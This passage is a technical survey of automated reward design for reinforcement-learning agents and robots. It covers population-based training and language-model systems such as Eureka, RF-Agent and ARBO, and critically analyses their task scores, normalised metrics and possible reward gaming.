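The final agents beat strong human players, and a pair of them captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Some of that advantage may have come from their new kind of memory network rather than from the evolved rewards. A separate test better isolates the effect of the rewards. It removed the opponents and counted how many flags two copies of an agent could fetch together, a task none of the agents had trained for. Agents from a population that used Quake's own points scheme (6 for a capture, 1 for a pick-up) fetched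 14 flags per match, while agents with the same network but evolved rewards fetched 23. The gain is large, but Quake's designers made those points for a scoreboard, so the test does not show whether evolved rewards would beat a reward carefully tuned for training.

The designers wanted agents that win, but they ranked the agents only on wins against each other, which could hide weaknesses that other opponents would exploit. Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional game testers to look for such weaknesses. After six hours of practice on one fixed map, the testers could win consistently by drawing maps of the agents' usual routes and avoiding them. On maps that changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time.

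### Simulated soccer

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, brought the same approach to simulated physics, with two-a-side soccer between simple bodies that could drive, turn and jump. They used four reward terms: scoring, conceding, the player's speed towards the ball, and the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal. Each term had its own weight αⱼ and its own discount γⱼ, so a player maximised the expected value of

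Σⱼ αⱼ Σₜ γⱼᵗ rⱼ(sₜ, aₜ)

The discount sets how far ahead the player looks. Players acted every 0.05 seconds, so a goal five seconds away counts for 37% of its value with a discount of 0.99 and almost nothing with a discount of 0.9. Using separate discounts for goals and for speed towards the ball lets a player care about distant goals while considering its speed only over the short term.

The outer measure was again match results, and the population had 32 agents. An agent became a candidate for replacement when its expected win rate against another agent fell below 47%. Over training, the relative weight on running at the ball fell quickly. The penalty for conceding a goal shrank towards zero at first and then grew again near the end, as the players learned to attack before they learned to defend. The discount factors for goals rose, and the discount factor for running at the ball fell.

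At first all the players chased the ball. Later, teammates spread out, and passes of more than ten metres became as common as interceptions over that distance, although none of the four terms rewarded passing. In this case the search reduced a kind of reward gaming, because chasing the ball earns shaping reward but does not win matches.

But match results depend on the opponents. Liu and colleagues tested their agents against three teams from earlier training schemes. The first team usually won or drew against the second, the second against the third, and the third against the first. The version with separate discounts learned faster than a version with one shared discount but ended up weaker against these teams. It came first, however, in a tournament among all the newly trained agents.

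Adding reward terms sometimes hurt performance. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) added shaping rewards to encourage coordinated play. The players moved and controlled the ball about as well as before, but sent it towards the goal roughly 30% more slowly and performed worse overall. The paper suggests that a population of 16 may have been too small to tune the longer list of weights.

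### DexPBT: a hand and an arm

*DexPBT* (Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to robot manipulation in the GPU simulator Isaac Gym. The robot was a seven-joint arm with a four-fingered, 16-joint hand. It had to pick up a box-shaped object and then either hold it at a target position, throw it into a container, or move and turn it to match a target position and orientation. The holding and turning tasks also had two-armed versions, in which the object had to be passed from one arm to the other. Performance was the number of successes in a row, up to 50. For holding and turning, the object eventually had to be within one centimetre of its target.

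The reward guides the robot through the task in stages:

r = r_reach + r_pick + r_targ − r_vel

- **Reaching:** r_reach = α_reach · max(d_closest − d, 0), where d is the distance from hand to object and d_closest is the smallest distance so far in the attempt.
- **Picking up:** r_pick pays α_pick times the object's height above the table until it passes 15 centimetres, then a single bonus, r_picked.
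- **Moving to the target:** r_targ = α_targ · max(d̂_closest − d̂, 0) once the robot has picked up the object, where d̂ is the distance from object to target. Arrival earns a large bonus, r_success.
- **Smoothness:** r_vel penalises joint speed.

Only one main reward term is active at a time. If the lifting and moving terms were both active, the robot might slide the object along the table to the edge nearest the target and leave it there, because lifting it would risk dropping it.

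The reaching and target terms reward only new progress. Suppose the hand starts 40 centimetres from the object, moves to 10, backs off to 30 and then comes in to 5. With α_reach = 50 and distances in metres, the policy receives 15 for the first 30 centimetres, nothing for backing off or returning to 10, and 2.5 for the last 5 centimetres. The total reaching reward cannot exceed 50 × 0.4 = 20.

A reward for being close, by contrast, accrues at every time step. If a robot earns 1 per step for holding the object near the target, and success ends the attempt and sets a new target far away, the robot can earn more by hovering just short of success. Under the progress rule, hovering earns nothing, and the robot can earn more only by finishing and starting on the next target.

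The lifting term lacks this protection because it rewards height at every step. With the initial settings, the policy receives about 3 per step for holding an object just below 15 centimetres. At a discount of 0.99, holding it there forever is worth about 300, the same as the bonus for lifting it past that height. The further reward for reaching the target, which includes a success bonus of 1,000, makes lifting clearly better. Whether lifting beats hovering therefore depends on the sizes of the coefficients, and a bad set of weights could bring hovering back.

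### How DexPBT ranked and changed its learners

Ranking on successes alone would have been unfair. Training began with a tolerance of 7.5 centimetres and tightened it by a tenth whenever a policy averaged more than three successes, down to one centimetre. Some learners therefore faced an easier test than others. Petrenko and colleagues ranked them with a separate meta-objective, where ε is the current tolerance in centimetres and N the number of successes:

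r_meta = (7.5 − ε)/6.5 + 0.01N while ε is above 1

r_meta = 1 + N once ε reaches 1

A learner with 10 successes at 4 centimetres scores 0.64, and one with 2 successes at 3 centimetres scores 0.71, so the more precise learner ranks higher. r_meta includes none of the reward coefficients, so a learner cannot rise in the ranking by inflating its own rewards.

The top 30% of learners carried on unchanged. The middle 40% kept their networks but mutated their settings, and the bottom 30% copied a top learner and mutated its settings. In a mutation, each setting had a 20% chance of being multiplied or divided by a random number between 1.1 and 1.5. Ranking began only after 200 million steps, and a mutated learner then had 50 million steps to adapt. The settings included five reward coefficients, the discount and several learning settings, but not the penalty on joint speed.

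For the best learner in one two-armed turning experiment, the coefficients changed as follows. The last column compares each one with the success bonus.

| Coefficient | Start | End | Change relative to r_success |
|---|---|---|---|
| α_reach | 50 | 74.8 | +13% |
| α_pick | 20 | 22.1 | −16% |
| r_picked | 300 | 414.4 | +4% |
| α_targ | 200 | 263.5 | 0% |
| r_success | 1,000 | 1,322.7 | – |

All five coefficients rose, but their proportions barely changed. Because the training code normalised returns, a rise shared by all five should have had little effect. By contrast, the PPO clipping setting, which limits how far each update can change the policy, went from 0.1 to 0.26. The starting coefficients were probably already good, leaving the search little to improve in this run.

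The method as a whole worked far better than ordinary training. Petrenko and colleagues compared the best policy from each population of eight with the best from eight independent PPO runs that used the same amount of computing. The population did better on every task, and on three of them ordinary training made almost no progress. In one-armed turning, none of the eight ordinary runs reached the one-centimetre tolerance. The two-armed population reached almost 40 successes in a row, and a population of 32 on the one-armed task passed 42. But they did not test a population whose reward coefficients stayed fixed, so the gain could have come almost entirely from copying networks and tuning learning settings.

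The best learner in the population of 32 sometimes put the object back on the table, turned it there and picked it up again. This is slower but lowers the risk of a drop, and r_meta counts successes without regard to speed. Whether this counts as gaming depends on whether the designer wanted a fast robot or a careful one. The policies also pushed the simulated robot to its physical limits, which Petrenko and colleagues warn could damage a real one. The reward penalised joint speed but the meta-objective did not, so the search did not directly select for gentler policies.

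### Isaac Lab and a wider benchmark

NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab* includes a version of DexPBT that reproduced the turning task with eight learners in about 16 hours. Its documentation, Isaac Sim's *Population Based Training*, describes a slightly different selection rule, which compares each learner with the average instead of replacing a fixed share of the population. In the example configuration, if the average is 20 successes with a standard deviation of 10, learners above 21 are leaders and those below 19 are underperformers. An underperformer copies a random leader and mutates the copied settings, or mutates its own if there is no leader. The method runs only with the reinforcement learning library rl_games, and the documentation recommends at least six learners.

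Only settings on a user-supplied list can mutate. The example list has eight settings, including the learning rate and the discount, but no reward weights.

Shahid, Narang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Population-Based Reinforcement Learning with GPU Accelerated Simulation*, likewise tuned only learning settings. They tested populations of 4 to 16 on four Isaac Gym tasks: an ANYmal on rough ground, a walking humanoid, a hand turning a cube and an arm picking up a nut. Population-based training beat ordinary training on three of the four tasks with PPO, three with SAC and all four with DDPG, which, like SAC, reuses old experience. Larger populations did not consistently do better, though on the humanoid with SAC, a population of eight beat ordinary training while a population of four did worse than it.

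Shahid and colleagues also ran the nut-picking policies on a real arm. The best of a population of eight succeeded in 27 of 30 attempts and the worst in 21, compared with 19 for the best ordinary policy. They ranked learners by average return, which was reasonable because all the learners shared one fixed reward.

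## Eureka: a language model that writes reward code

A search over programs can add a reward term that a weight search can't, because a program can compute any quantity from the robot's state. Researchers searched over reward programs long before they had useful language models. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) used genetic programming, an evolutionary search that randomly alters and recombines small programs instead of numbers. Each program was a reward function for the hungry-and-thirsty grid.

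An evolutionary search with only hunger and thirst as inputs found a better reward than Singh and colleagues' exhaustive search, because evolution could use any number instead of a few preset values. Adding the agent's position as an input made the reward slightly better, although the search took about ten generations to catch up with the one without it. Adding up to four inputs of random numbers slowed the search only a little. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) described the method at greater length.

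Random edits are practical in a small grid, where training an agent takes little compute. They work poorly for robots because most random changes to a program break it or do nothing useful, and testing each one requires a training run. A language model has learned from a lot of human code and text, so its edits usually run and are usually relevant to the task.

### From templates to free-form code

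The first systems of this kind for robots gave the model little freedom. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, used rewards of the form

R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Here rᵢ is the difference between what the robot is doing and a target ψᵢ, and nᵢ converts it to a non-negative magnitude. For body height h, the difference is h − ψ. People wrote the terms in advance, and GPT-4 chose which to use and set their weights and targets.

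GPT-4 first completed an English template describing the motion, then turned the description into code that set the numbers. Without the first step, its code often rewarded an open drawer but did not reward moving the hand to the handle.

Yu and colleagues' system used a planner to compute the robot's movements in real time, without reinforcement learning or an outer loop, so a user could see the result immediately and type a correction. With four instructions, a user could make a simulated quadruped stand up and moonwalk. The system reliably completed 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which the model called ready-made skills. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that preset reward terms made their system more stable but less flexible. For example, it could not write a reward that changed over time.

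Three months later, *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) dropped the template and had GPT-4 write the whole reward program. The prompt included a summary of the environment written as Python classes, a list of useful functions and, in some runs, an expert's reward for a similar task. Sending the error message back to GPT-4 when a program crashed cut the error rate from 10% to almost zero.

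On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated rewards did about as well as the experts' or better, even though Xie and colleagues had tuned the learning settings for the experts' rewards. When a policy failed, a person watched the video and typed a comment, and GPT-4 revised the reward. Eureka replaced that person with a task score and an automatic summary of the training run.

### The Eureka loop

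Ma and colleagues released Eureka in October 2023. Apart from one comparison with GPT-3.5, they used a version of GPT-4 from March of that year, so their results show what an early and now long-outdated model could do. Eureka is an outer loop with a language model as the proposer:

1. A script extracts the part of the environment's source code that computes the robot's observations, leaving out any existing reward. GPT-4 receives this code, a short description of the task and some general tips on writing rewards.
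2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently of each other. Each must return the total reward and the value of every term in it.
3. The system trains one policy on each program that runs, using PPO with the benchmark's default settings, and computes the task score.
4. It takes the candidate with the highest score and writes a summary of its training run. For each term, the summary lists the average value at ten points during training, along with the maximum, mean and minimum. It lists the same figures for the task score and the length of the attempts.
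5. GPT-4 receives the winning program and its summary and writes 16 new programs.
6. After five iterations, the search returns the candidate with the highest score from any iteration.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times, generating up to 400 candidates. One search took less than a day on eight data-centre GPUs.

Sampling 16 programs at once protects against faulty code. If 70% of first attempts crashed, the chance of all 16 crashing would be 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.3%. In every environment tested, at least one of the first 16 programs ran.

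The summary in step 4, called reward reflection, gives GPT-4 a reason for a low score as well as the score. In one search on the simulated humanoid, the reward was exp(v) + exp(h), where v is forward speed and h is the height of the torso. The summary showed the speed term rising from 1 to 204 during training while the height term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 changed the terms to exp(v/5) and exp(h/10) and added a penalty for energy use. Running at 5.3 metres per second now added 2.9 to the reward instead of 200, so the speed term was no longer far larger than the other terms. The task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

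GPT-4's prompt guides this kind of diagnosis with rules that an experienced human tuner would recognise: rewrite the whole reward if the success rate stays near zero, rescale or drop a term whose value barely changes, and shrink a term that is much larger than the others.

The environment code also contains human knowledge. For the humanoid, it includes the distance to a far-off target at the current and previous steps, scaled by the length of a step. The difference between these two values is almost exactly the task score. GPT-4 isn't given the formula for F, but in this case the code already contains the main quantities needed to compute it.

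Eureka's search has no lasting population and never combines two candidates, although Ma and colleagues call it evolutionary. *REvolve* (2024), which presents a system that does maintain a population, classes Eureka as a greedy search. Each iteration starts from the best of the latest 16 programs, even if an earlier program scored higher. The earlier program can still be chosen as the final answer, but it no longer appears in GPT-4's prompt. This keeps the prompt shorter, but it also means GPT-4 can repeat a mistake from two iterations before.

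### Three kinds of edit

Ma and colleagues illustrate the edits with a simulated Shadow Hand, a robot hand with five fingers, that has to turn an object to a target orientation. Let e be the orientation error, d the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip and ω the speed at which the object is turning. GPT-4's first reward was

exp(−20e) + d

and after several edits it became

0.5 exp(−30e) + 0.3 exp(−10d) − 0.2 p(ω)

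where p(ω) = exp(−5(ω − 0.5)) if ω is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

- **A changed constant:** The 20 became 30, so the reward falls off faster as the error grows. At an error of 0.05, the exponential drops from 0.37 to 0.22.
- **A changed formula:** The first version added the distance d itself, so it paid the hand for keeping its fingers away from the object. The new version pays most when a finger touches the object. A weight search could have reversed the sign, but it could not have turned a straight line into an exponential.
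- **A new term:** GPT-4 added p(ω) as a penalty for turning the object too fast.

Above the threshold, the new term's penalty shrinks as the object turns faster, the reverse of what a penalty for fast turning should do. The value of p falls from 0.61 at ω = 0.6, just above the threshold, to 0.0006 at ω = 2. Ma and colleagues present the term as an improvement and do not mention the reversal.

The same mistake appears in another of the paper's examples, where the threshold is 5 and the penalty falls below 0.01 once the object turns half a unit faster than that. The task score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43 consecutive successes after GPT-4 added the term. Chance could easily explain a rise of that size, since each candidate gets only one training run and the search reports the best of 16.

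Eureka keeps a program if its policy scores well, even if some terms don't do what their names suggest. Ma and colleagues rightly point out that their rewards are easier to read than many human ones, which are full of disabled lines from earlier attempts. A reader can find the reversed penalty in a minute or two, but the search has no step that would detect it.

### What the task scores measure

The benchmarks supplied a task score for every task. Most are very short:

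| Task | Task score F | Not measured |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Distance moved forward in one step | Gait, effort, strain on the joints |
| ANYmal | Minus the sum of the errors in speed and turning rate | Torque, jerky motion, dragging feet |
| Shadow Hand | Successes in a row, each with a rotation error below 0.1 | Force on the object, wear on the fingers |
| FrankaCabinet | 1 if the drawer position is above 0.39, otherwise 0 | How the arm opens it, and whether it grips the handle |
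| Kettle | 1 if the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, otherwise 0 | Whether the kettle tips or any water comes out |
| GraspAndPlace | 1 if the block is within 0.2 of the bucket, otherwise 0 | Whether the block is inside the bucket |
| SwingCup | 1 if the rotation error is below 0.785 (45 degrees), otherwise 0 | Whether both hands hold the cup |

ANYmal's task score covers only the first two of the nine reward terms that Rudin and colleagues used for the same robot. In the Kettle task's description, one hand holds the kettle, the other holds the bucket, and the robot pours. But a policy that holds an upright kettle next to the bucket gets the maximum score.

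Using a language model makes this less dangerous than in a blind search. GPT-4 receives the task description as well as the scores, so it may well write terms for gripping the kettle, and many of its candidates will probably produce roughly the behaviour a person would expect. But the search will still select a candidate that knocks the kettle over if that gets the spout to the bucket more reliably.

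The task description and the score can conflict. In the description of DoorOpenInward, the hands' task is to close an open door. The score counts a success when a door-handle distance is above 0.5, while the score for DoorCloseInward requires it to be below 0.5. This suggests that the DoorOpenInward score matches the task's name and the description is wrong. The search will favour rewards that satisfy the score, however GPT-4 interprets the description.

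### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on nine standard Isaac Gym tasks, from balancing a pole to turning an object in one hand, and on 20 tasks for a pair of Shadow Hands. They compared its rewards with those the benchmarks' designers had written. Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

The 83% appears to include ties. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or exceeded the human reward on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

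The 52% is an average of scores calculated as

(Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|

where "sparse" is the result of training directly on the task score. A value of 1 means that Eureka did as well as the human reward, and the average was about 1.52. If the human reward barely improves on sparse training, the denominator is tiny and the ratio can become enormous. One Eureka reward for opening the drawer scored 11.98. To limit the influence of such cases, Ma and colleagues counted any value above 3 as 3 and any value below 0 as 0. The average therefore can't be read as 52% more speed or 52% more successes. A more concrete result comes from a humanoid in a different simulator, MuJoCo, which ran at 7.68 with Eureka's reward and 5.92 with the official one, a gain of 30%.

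The comparison also favours the search because it measures forward progress, the only criterion Eureka used to choose its rewards. Faust and colleagues' 489% improvement on Humanoid favours the search in the same way. The benchmark's own humanoid reward includes penalties for energy use, joints at their limits and falling, so its human designers may have deliberately given up some speed for a gentler gait.

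### How they scored the final rewards

Each candidate reward got one training run during the search. The best of 400 such runs probably owed part of its score to a lucky seed, so Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each final reward, which removes most of that benefit. They took the highest task score from ten checkpoints in each run and averaged the five results.

Taking the best of ten checkpoints raises every method's reported score, especially when training is erratic. In one run with the human reward for CatchUnderarm, in which one hand throws an object to the other, the success rate peaked at 0.33 and fell to 0.03 by the last recorded checkpoint. The paper lists the human reward's success rate as 0.33. On average, training on the two-handed tasks was less smooth with Eureka's rewards than with the human ones, so using the best checkpoint may have helped Eureka slightly.

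However, the benchmarks' designers had tuned the PPO learning settings to suit the human rewards, and Ma and colleagues left them unchanged. This put Eureka at a disadvantage, which makes its frequent wins more impressive.

However, the search selected its rewards under those same settings. Booth and colleagues ranked thousands of rewards for the hungry-and-thirsty grid by task score and found that changing the algorithm or its settings produced largely uncorrelated rankings. When they asked 30 experts to design a reward and choose the settings, 68% produced rewards overfitted to the settings they had chosen. The rewards Eureka selected may be overfitted to PPO in the same way, and five more runs of the same PPO would not reveal this.

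### Where the improvement came from

In one of several experiments that removed or replaced part of the system, GPT-4 saw only the task score and not the values of the individual reward terms. The average normalised score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, with the largest drops for the more complex robots. For this test, Ma and colleagues averaged over the five searches instead of taking the best, so the 28.6% cannot be subtracted directly from the 52%.

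Revising rewards also worked better than writing more first attempts. Two iterations of 16 programs outperformed 32 programs written from scratch on both sets of tasks. With the weaker GPT-3.5, Eureka's scores fell but still matched or exceeded those of the human rewards on most Isaac tasks.

The Eureka paper also compares Eureka with a version of the template method from Yu and colleagues. The template version did reasonably well on simple tasks such as pole balancing but far worse on complex ones, and one of its rewards for the humanoid scored zero. It had fewer candidates than Eureka, 80 in all, but Eureka was already ahead after its first iteration, when both had the same number. A more serious problem with the comparison is that this version gave every reward term the same weight, whereas GPT-4 set the weights in the original system.

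The obvious missing comparison is with a weight search. Ma and colleagues did not take the terms of the human rewards and spend 400 training runs on tuning their weights. One of their own examples suggests that this might have worked well. They let Eureka start from the human reward for Kettle, and list a success rate of 0.11 for the original and 0.91 for Eureka's revision. Let x be the distance from spout to bucket, and let R and L be the total distances from the fingers of each hand to the handles. Once both hands are close enough, the original reward is, apart from a constant,

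0.5 − 2x − R − L

and the revised reward is

5(1 − 2x) − 3(1 − exp(−0.1R)) − 2(1 − exp(−0.1L))

For distances under a metre, 1 − exp(−0.1R) is almost the same as 0.1R, so the revision amounts to roughly 5 − 10x − 0.3R − 0.2L. Moving the spout a centimetre closer added twice as much reward as reducing R by a centimetre in the original, and adds about 33 times as much in the revision. The other important change is in the constant. The spout term switches on only when the hands are close, and in the original it was negative unless the spout was within 25 centimetres of the bucket, so the robot could lose reward by getting into position. The revision increases that distance to 50 centimetres.

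Both changes are essentially changes of numbers, so a search over the weights and that one constant could have found them. GPT-4 probably needed far fewer attempts than a blind search would, which helps when each attempt takes a lot of computation, but this is different from inventing terms that nobody had thought of. Ma and colleagues similarly conclude from these experiments that human designers seem to know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them.

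Memorisation probably doesn't explain Eureka's results. Both benchmarks came out around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have seen much of the human reward code. Repeating the experiment with a current model would require new tasks, because the benchmarks and many of Eureka's own rewards have been public for years.

### Pen spinning

In the most striking demonstration, a simulated Shadow Hand spun a pen around its fingers. Ma and colleagues described the movement as a series of target poses for the pen. When the pen reached one pose, the next became the target, and completing the series counted as one cycle.

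A policy trained on the series of spinning poses from the start never completed a cycle. Eureka therefore used a curriculum, which means training on an easier task first. It wrote a reward for turning the pen to random poses and trained a policy with it. That policy could not complete a cycle either, but after further training with the same reward and the spinning poses as targets, it learned to spin the pen for many cycles in a row.

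Eureka wrote the reward, but people chose the two stages and the poses. The task score was unusually hard to game, because a hand can't pass through a long series of precise poses without turning the pen. The score does not show that the movement would be safe for a real hand, since the experiment was run entirely in simulation.

### Different from human rewards

Ma and colleagues also tested whether Eureka had just reproduced the human rewards. They computed both rewards at every step of a training run on a Eureka reward and measured the correlation between them. Most Eureka rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones and outperformed them. The correlation was lower on harder tasks, and a few of the best rewards correlated negatively. They explain that human rewards are further from optimal on hard tasks, which leaves more room for a better design.

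The same pattern would appear if the search had fitted its rewards to the task score. A human reward that penalises effort will correlate less with a reward that ignores effort, and the second may well score higher on distance. On harder tasks, human designers tend to add more terms for reasons other than the score, so a search can gain more by leaving them out.

Correlation is also a crude way to compare rewards. The drawer reward that scored 11.98 includes the term exp(20x), where x is how far the drawer is open. This term is 1 for a closed drawer and about 2,400 at the success threshold of 0.39, while neither of the other two terms can exceed 1. A human reward that rises linearly with x would rank every drawer position in the same order but could correlate weakly with such a steep curve.

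But that can't explain this reward's correlation of −0.30, because two quantities that both rise with x cannot correlate negatively. The human reward must also have given credit for something the robot did less of when Eureka's reward was high. This might have been a firm grip on the handle or something unimportant. The task score doesn't show which, because it measures only whether the drawer is open.

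Another negatively correlated reward, for turning an object in the hand, scored 1.45 times the human level. Simulators store an orientation as four numbers called a quaternion. Multiplying each of the object's four numbers by the target's corresponding number and adding the products gives q, which is 1 or −1 when the orientations match and 0 when they are half a turn apart. GPT-4 wrote the orientation term as exp(−0.5 · min(q, 1 − q)). Its comment says this keeps the distance between 0 and 1, but the distance is negative whenever q is negative. The term equals 1 for a match with q = 1, 1 for an object half a turn away, and 1.65 for a match with q = −1.

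A policy can learn from this term by always aiming for q = −1, which is a correct match. Ma and colleagues suggest that rewards like these may reveal new, counterintuitive design principles. This one looks more like a programming mistake that happened to train well. It probably did no harm, because the task score checked the orientation directly, and a reward that trained the hand to hold the object in the wrong orientation would have scored too low to be selected.

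So an odd reward is not in itself a sign of gaming. With a task score like the Shadow Hand's, strange code can still produce a policy that gets the object into the right position. But with a score like Kettle's, it could produce a policy that scores just as well without ever pouring. Measuring energy use, grip or spilled water in the final policies would help distinguish these cases. Ma and colleagues judged Eureka's rewards by the same task scores that the search had used to select them, apart from a small study in which people compared videos of two running humanoids.

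## Populations, search trees and agents after Eureka, and how they compare

Eureka builds each batch of rewards from the best program in the previous batch, so the other 15 programs have no further influence, although each also required a training run. Most later systems keep Eureka's loop but change what information the model receives about past attempts and how the search selects which rewards to build on.

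### Populations and roles

REvolve, as *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes it, keeps several small populations of rewards called islands. For each new candidate, it picks an island and draws one or two parents from it, favouring high scorers. The language model edits a single parent or combines two, and the new reward joins the island only if it scores at least the island's average. Because the islands are separate, a strong design on one can't crowd out a different design on another. The original REvolve ranks rewards by human preferences, but the comparisons below all use an automatic version that ranks them by a computed score.

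*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model three roles, each with its own prompt. All three draw on a shared pool of the five best rewards found so far. The Explorer reads two of them and writes a deliberately different one. The Guardian makes small repairs to the best one, such as rescaling a term that is too large, and the Evolver combines two. Each round has 16 candidates. The first round uses no roles. In the second, the Explorer writes 12 candidates and the other two roles write two each. By the fifth, the Explorer writes none.

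On a task in which a robot hand turns an object, the Guardian's rewards scored 18.8 on average and the Explorer's 4.9. But a search needs only an occasional good reward from the Explorer, and when Chang and colleagues removed the Explorer on two tasks, performance fell on both.

They also found that extra rounds of feedback helped more than larger batches. On the Ant task, five rounds of eight candidates scored 6.57, while three rounds of 16 scored 5.76 despite training eight more policies. The five-round setup also scored higher on the two hand tasks they tested. Enlarging the pool from five rewards to 16 cut the Ant score from 7.26 to 3.84. They attribute this drop to the search building on mediocre parents more often.

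### R*: setting the numbers without training a policy

R*, a system from 2025, alternates between changing a reward's structure and fitting its numbers. To change the structure, a language model revises the best reward so far, with a hint to improve, remove or add a term. R* produces a quarter of each batch without calling the model, by copying a term from one stored reward into another.

The parameter stage then works on recorded behaviour, cut into short segments:

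1. The language model writes several critics, which are small programs that compare two segments and pick the better one.
2. The critics judge many pairs of segments.
3. An optimiser adjusts the constants in the reward until it agrees with the critics as closely as possible.

The last step uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in total reward into a probability. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards for segments A and B, then

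P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

The optimiser minimises the sum of −ln P(preferred segment beats the other) over all the pairs.

Suppose a reward is speed minus 0.2 times effort. Segment A has a total speed of 10 and a total effort of 4, while B has 12 and 9. The reward gives A 9.2 and B 10.2, so the probability that A beats B is 0.27. If the critics prefer A, this pair's loss is 1.31. Raising the effort weight to 0.6 changes the totals to 7.6 and 6.6, the probability to 0.73 and this pair's loss to 0.31.

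A Bayesian or evolutionary search would have to train a policy to test a new weight. R* only has to recompute the reward on stored segments, and its optimiser can follow the reward's gradient because the reward is a known formula. Tuning a dozen weights therefore takes little compute.

However, the parameter stage maximises the reward's agreement with the critics rather than maximising the task score. The same language model writes the critics and the reward, so both may contain the same mistake about the task. The task score still ranks the policies trained on the refitted rewards, so a bad refit should score poorly.

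### RF-Agent: a tree of revisions

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, store every reward in a tree, where each branch is a series of revisions. To choose which reward to revise next, the search starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

Q + λ(√(2 ln(N + 1) / n) + v)

Here Q is the child's score (scaled to between 0 and 1), N is the number of visits to the parent, and n is the number of visits to the child. The last term, v, comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. The factor λ shrinks as the search goes on.

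Suppose the search has visited a parent 20 times, and ignore v. One child has a score of 0.8 and 12 visits, and another has a score of 0.6 and three visits. If λ is 0.4, their values are 1.08 and 1.17, so the search selects the weaker but less explored child. When λ falls to 0.1, the values are 0.87 and 0.74, and the search selects the stronger child. After each trial, a parent's Q also moves towards that of its best child, so the search can still select a poor reward that has a good descendant.

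The language model then revises the chosen reward in one of five ways. It can change the structure, change only the weights, borrow terms from high-scoring rewards, reason about the revisions that led to the chosen reward, or write a reward unlike those already in the tree. Changing only the weights amounts to one trial of a weight search in which the language model picks the values.

With 80 candidates per search and rewards written by GPT-4o, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 on seven Isaac Gym tasks, compared with 2.03 for REvolve and 2.00 for Eureka. On this scale, 0 is the result of training directly on the task score and 1 is the result of training on the benchmark's human-written reward. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent scored 1.70 and Eureka 0.63, so Eureka gained more from the better language model than it would have from switching to RF-Agent's tree search.

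These averages depend heavily on one task, opening a drawer. The human reward succeeds there 11% of the time and direct training 4%, so every seven percentage points of success add a full point to the score. RF-Agent's 79% becomes a score of 10.7, while its score on every other task is about 2.1 or less. Ma and colleagues capped such scores at 3 in the Eureka paper, but Gao and colleagues did not. Chang and colleagues' averages have the same problem.

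| Method | Gao and colleagues, all tasks | Without the drawer | Chang and colleagues, all tasks | Without the drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R²E | – | – | 2.49 | 1.36 |
| RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| REvolve | 2.03 | 1.11 | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 | 1.46 | 1.13 |

Excluding the drawer task, each team's own method still ranks first, but by a much smaller margin. REvolve and Eureka perform similarly enough that their order differs between the two studies.

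### EvoNav: cheap tests before full training

All these systems fully train a policy on nearly every candidate reward. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) first runs two tests that take less compute. Its task is for a simulated robot to cross a space where up to 20 people are walking around.

The first test involves no training. It uses 100 recorded scenes, each with ten different robot trajectories. A fixed rule ranks the trajectories, putting success ahead of progress and progress ahead of collisions. The candidate reward ranks the same trajectories by total reward, and its score is the correlation between the two rankings. Eight candidates evolve this way for ten generations, each of which takes a few minutes of computing. The second test has 16 rounds. In each round, every candidate trains a small policy for 8,000 steps, and the language model uses the results to revise the reward.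 The system trains full policies only after both tests, for ten million steps each, in three further rounds. The 128 short runs together take about a tenth as many steps as a single full run.

With the final reward, the robot reached its goal 93.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% for a hand-written reward and 86.7% for Eureka's. Nearly all of the gain came from the first two stages, which take less computation and already produced a reward that reached 92.9%. Full training reduced collisions from 5.9% to 4.5%, but the robot ran out of time more often. Under the final reward, the robot also spent 7.7% of its time in places people were about to enter, compared with 4.2% under the hand-written reward.

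This approach works only if candidates that do well in tests that use little compute also do well after full training. As evidence, Zhao and colleagues show that the spread of performance looks similar at each stage, but this doesn't establish that the same candidates perform best each time.

A test that takes little compute can also be too easy to pass. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* checked whether each candidate gave more reward to a recorded expert than to a random policy, and the check rejected none of roughly 600 candidates. Current language models rarely write a reward bad enough to fail this check, so a useful test has to separate good rewards from merely plausible ones.

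### ARBO: an agent reads the whole record

In September 2026, Li and colleagues measured how much past work a fixed selection rule ignores. In one tree search with 128 candidates, 79% of them never appeared in a later prompt. Their own system, ARBO (Agentic Reward Black-box Optimization), keeps everything and lets an agent decide what to read. The agent is a language model that can run commands, search files and write code. Each round has four steps:

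1. A short script tells the agent either to improve the best reward so far or to start a new design. It asks for new designs in the first five rounds, and again after 20 rounds in a row without progress.
2. The agent looks through the record, which holds the code and score of every candidate, the training curve of every reward term, and the error messages from programs that crashed. It also has its own notes from the previous round.
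3. It writes as many candidates as it thinks useful, up to a limit, and replaces its notes with a new diagnosis and a hypothesis for each candidate.
4. A separate program, the evaluator, trains a policy on each candidate, computes the task score and adds the results to the record.

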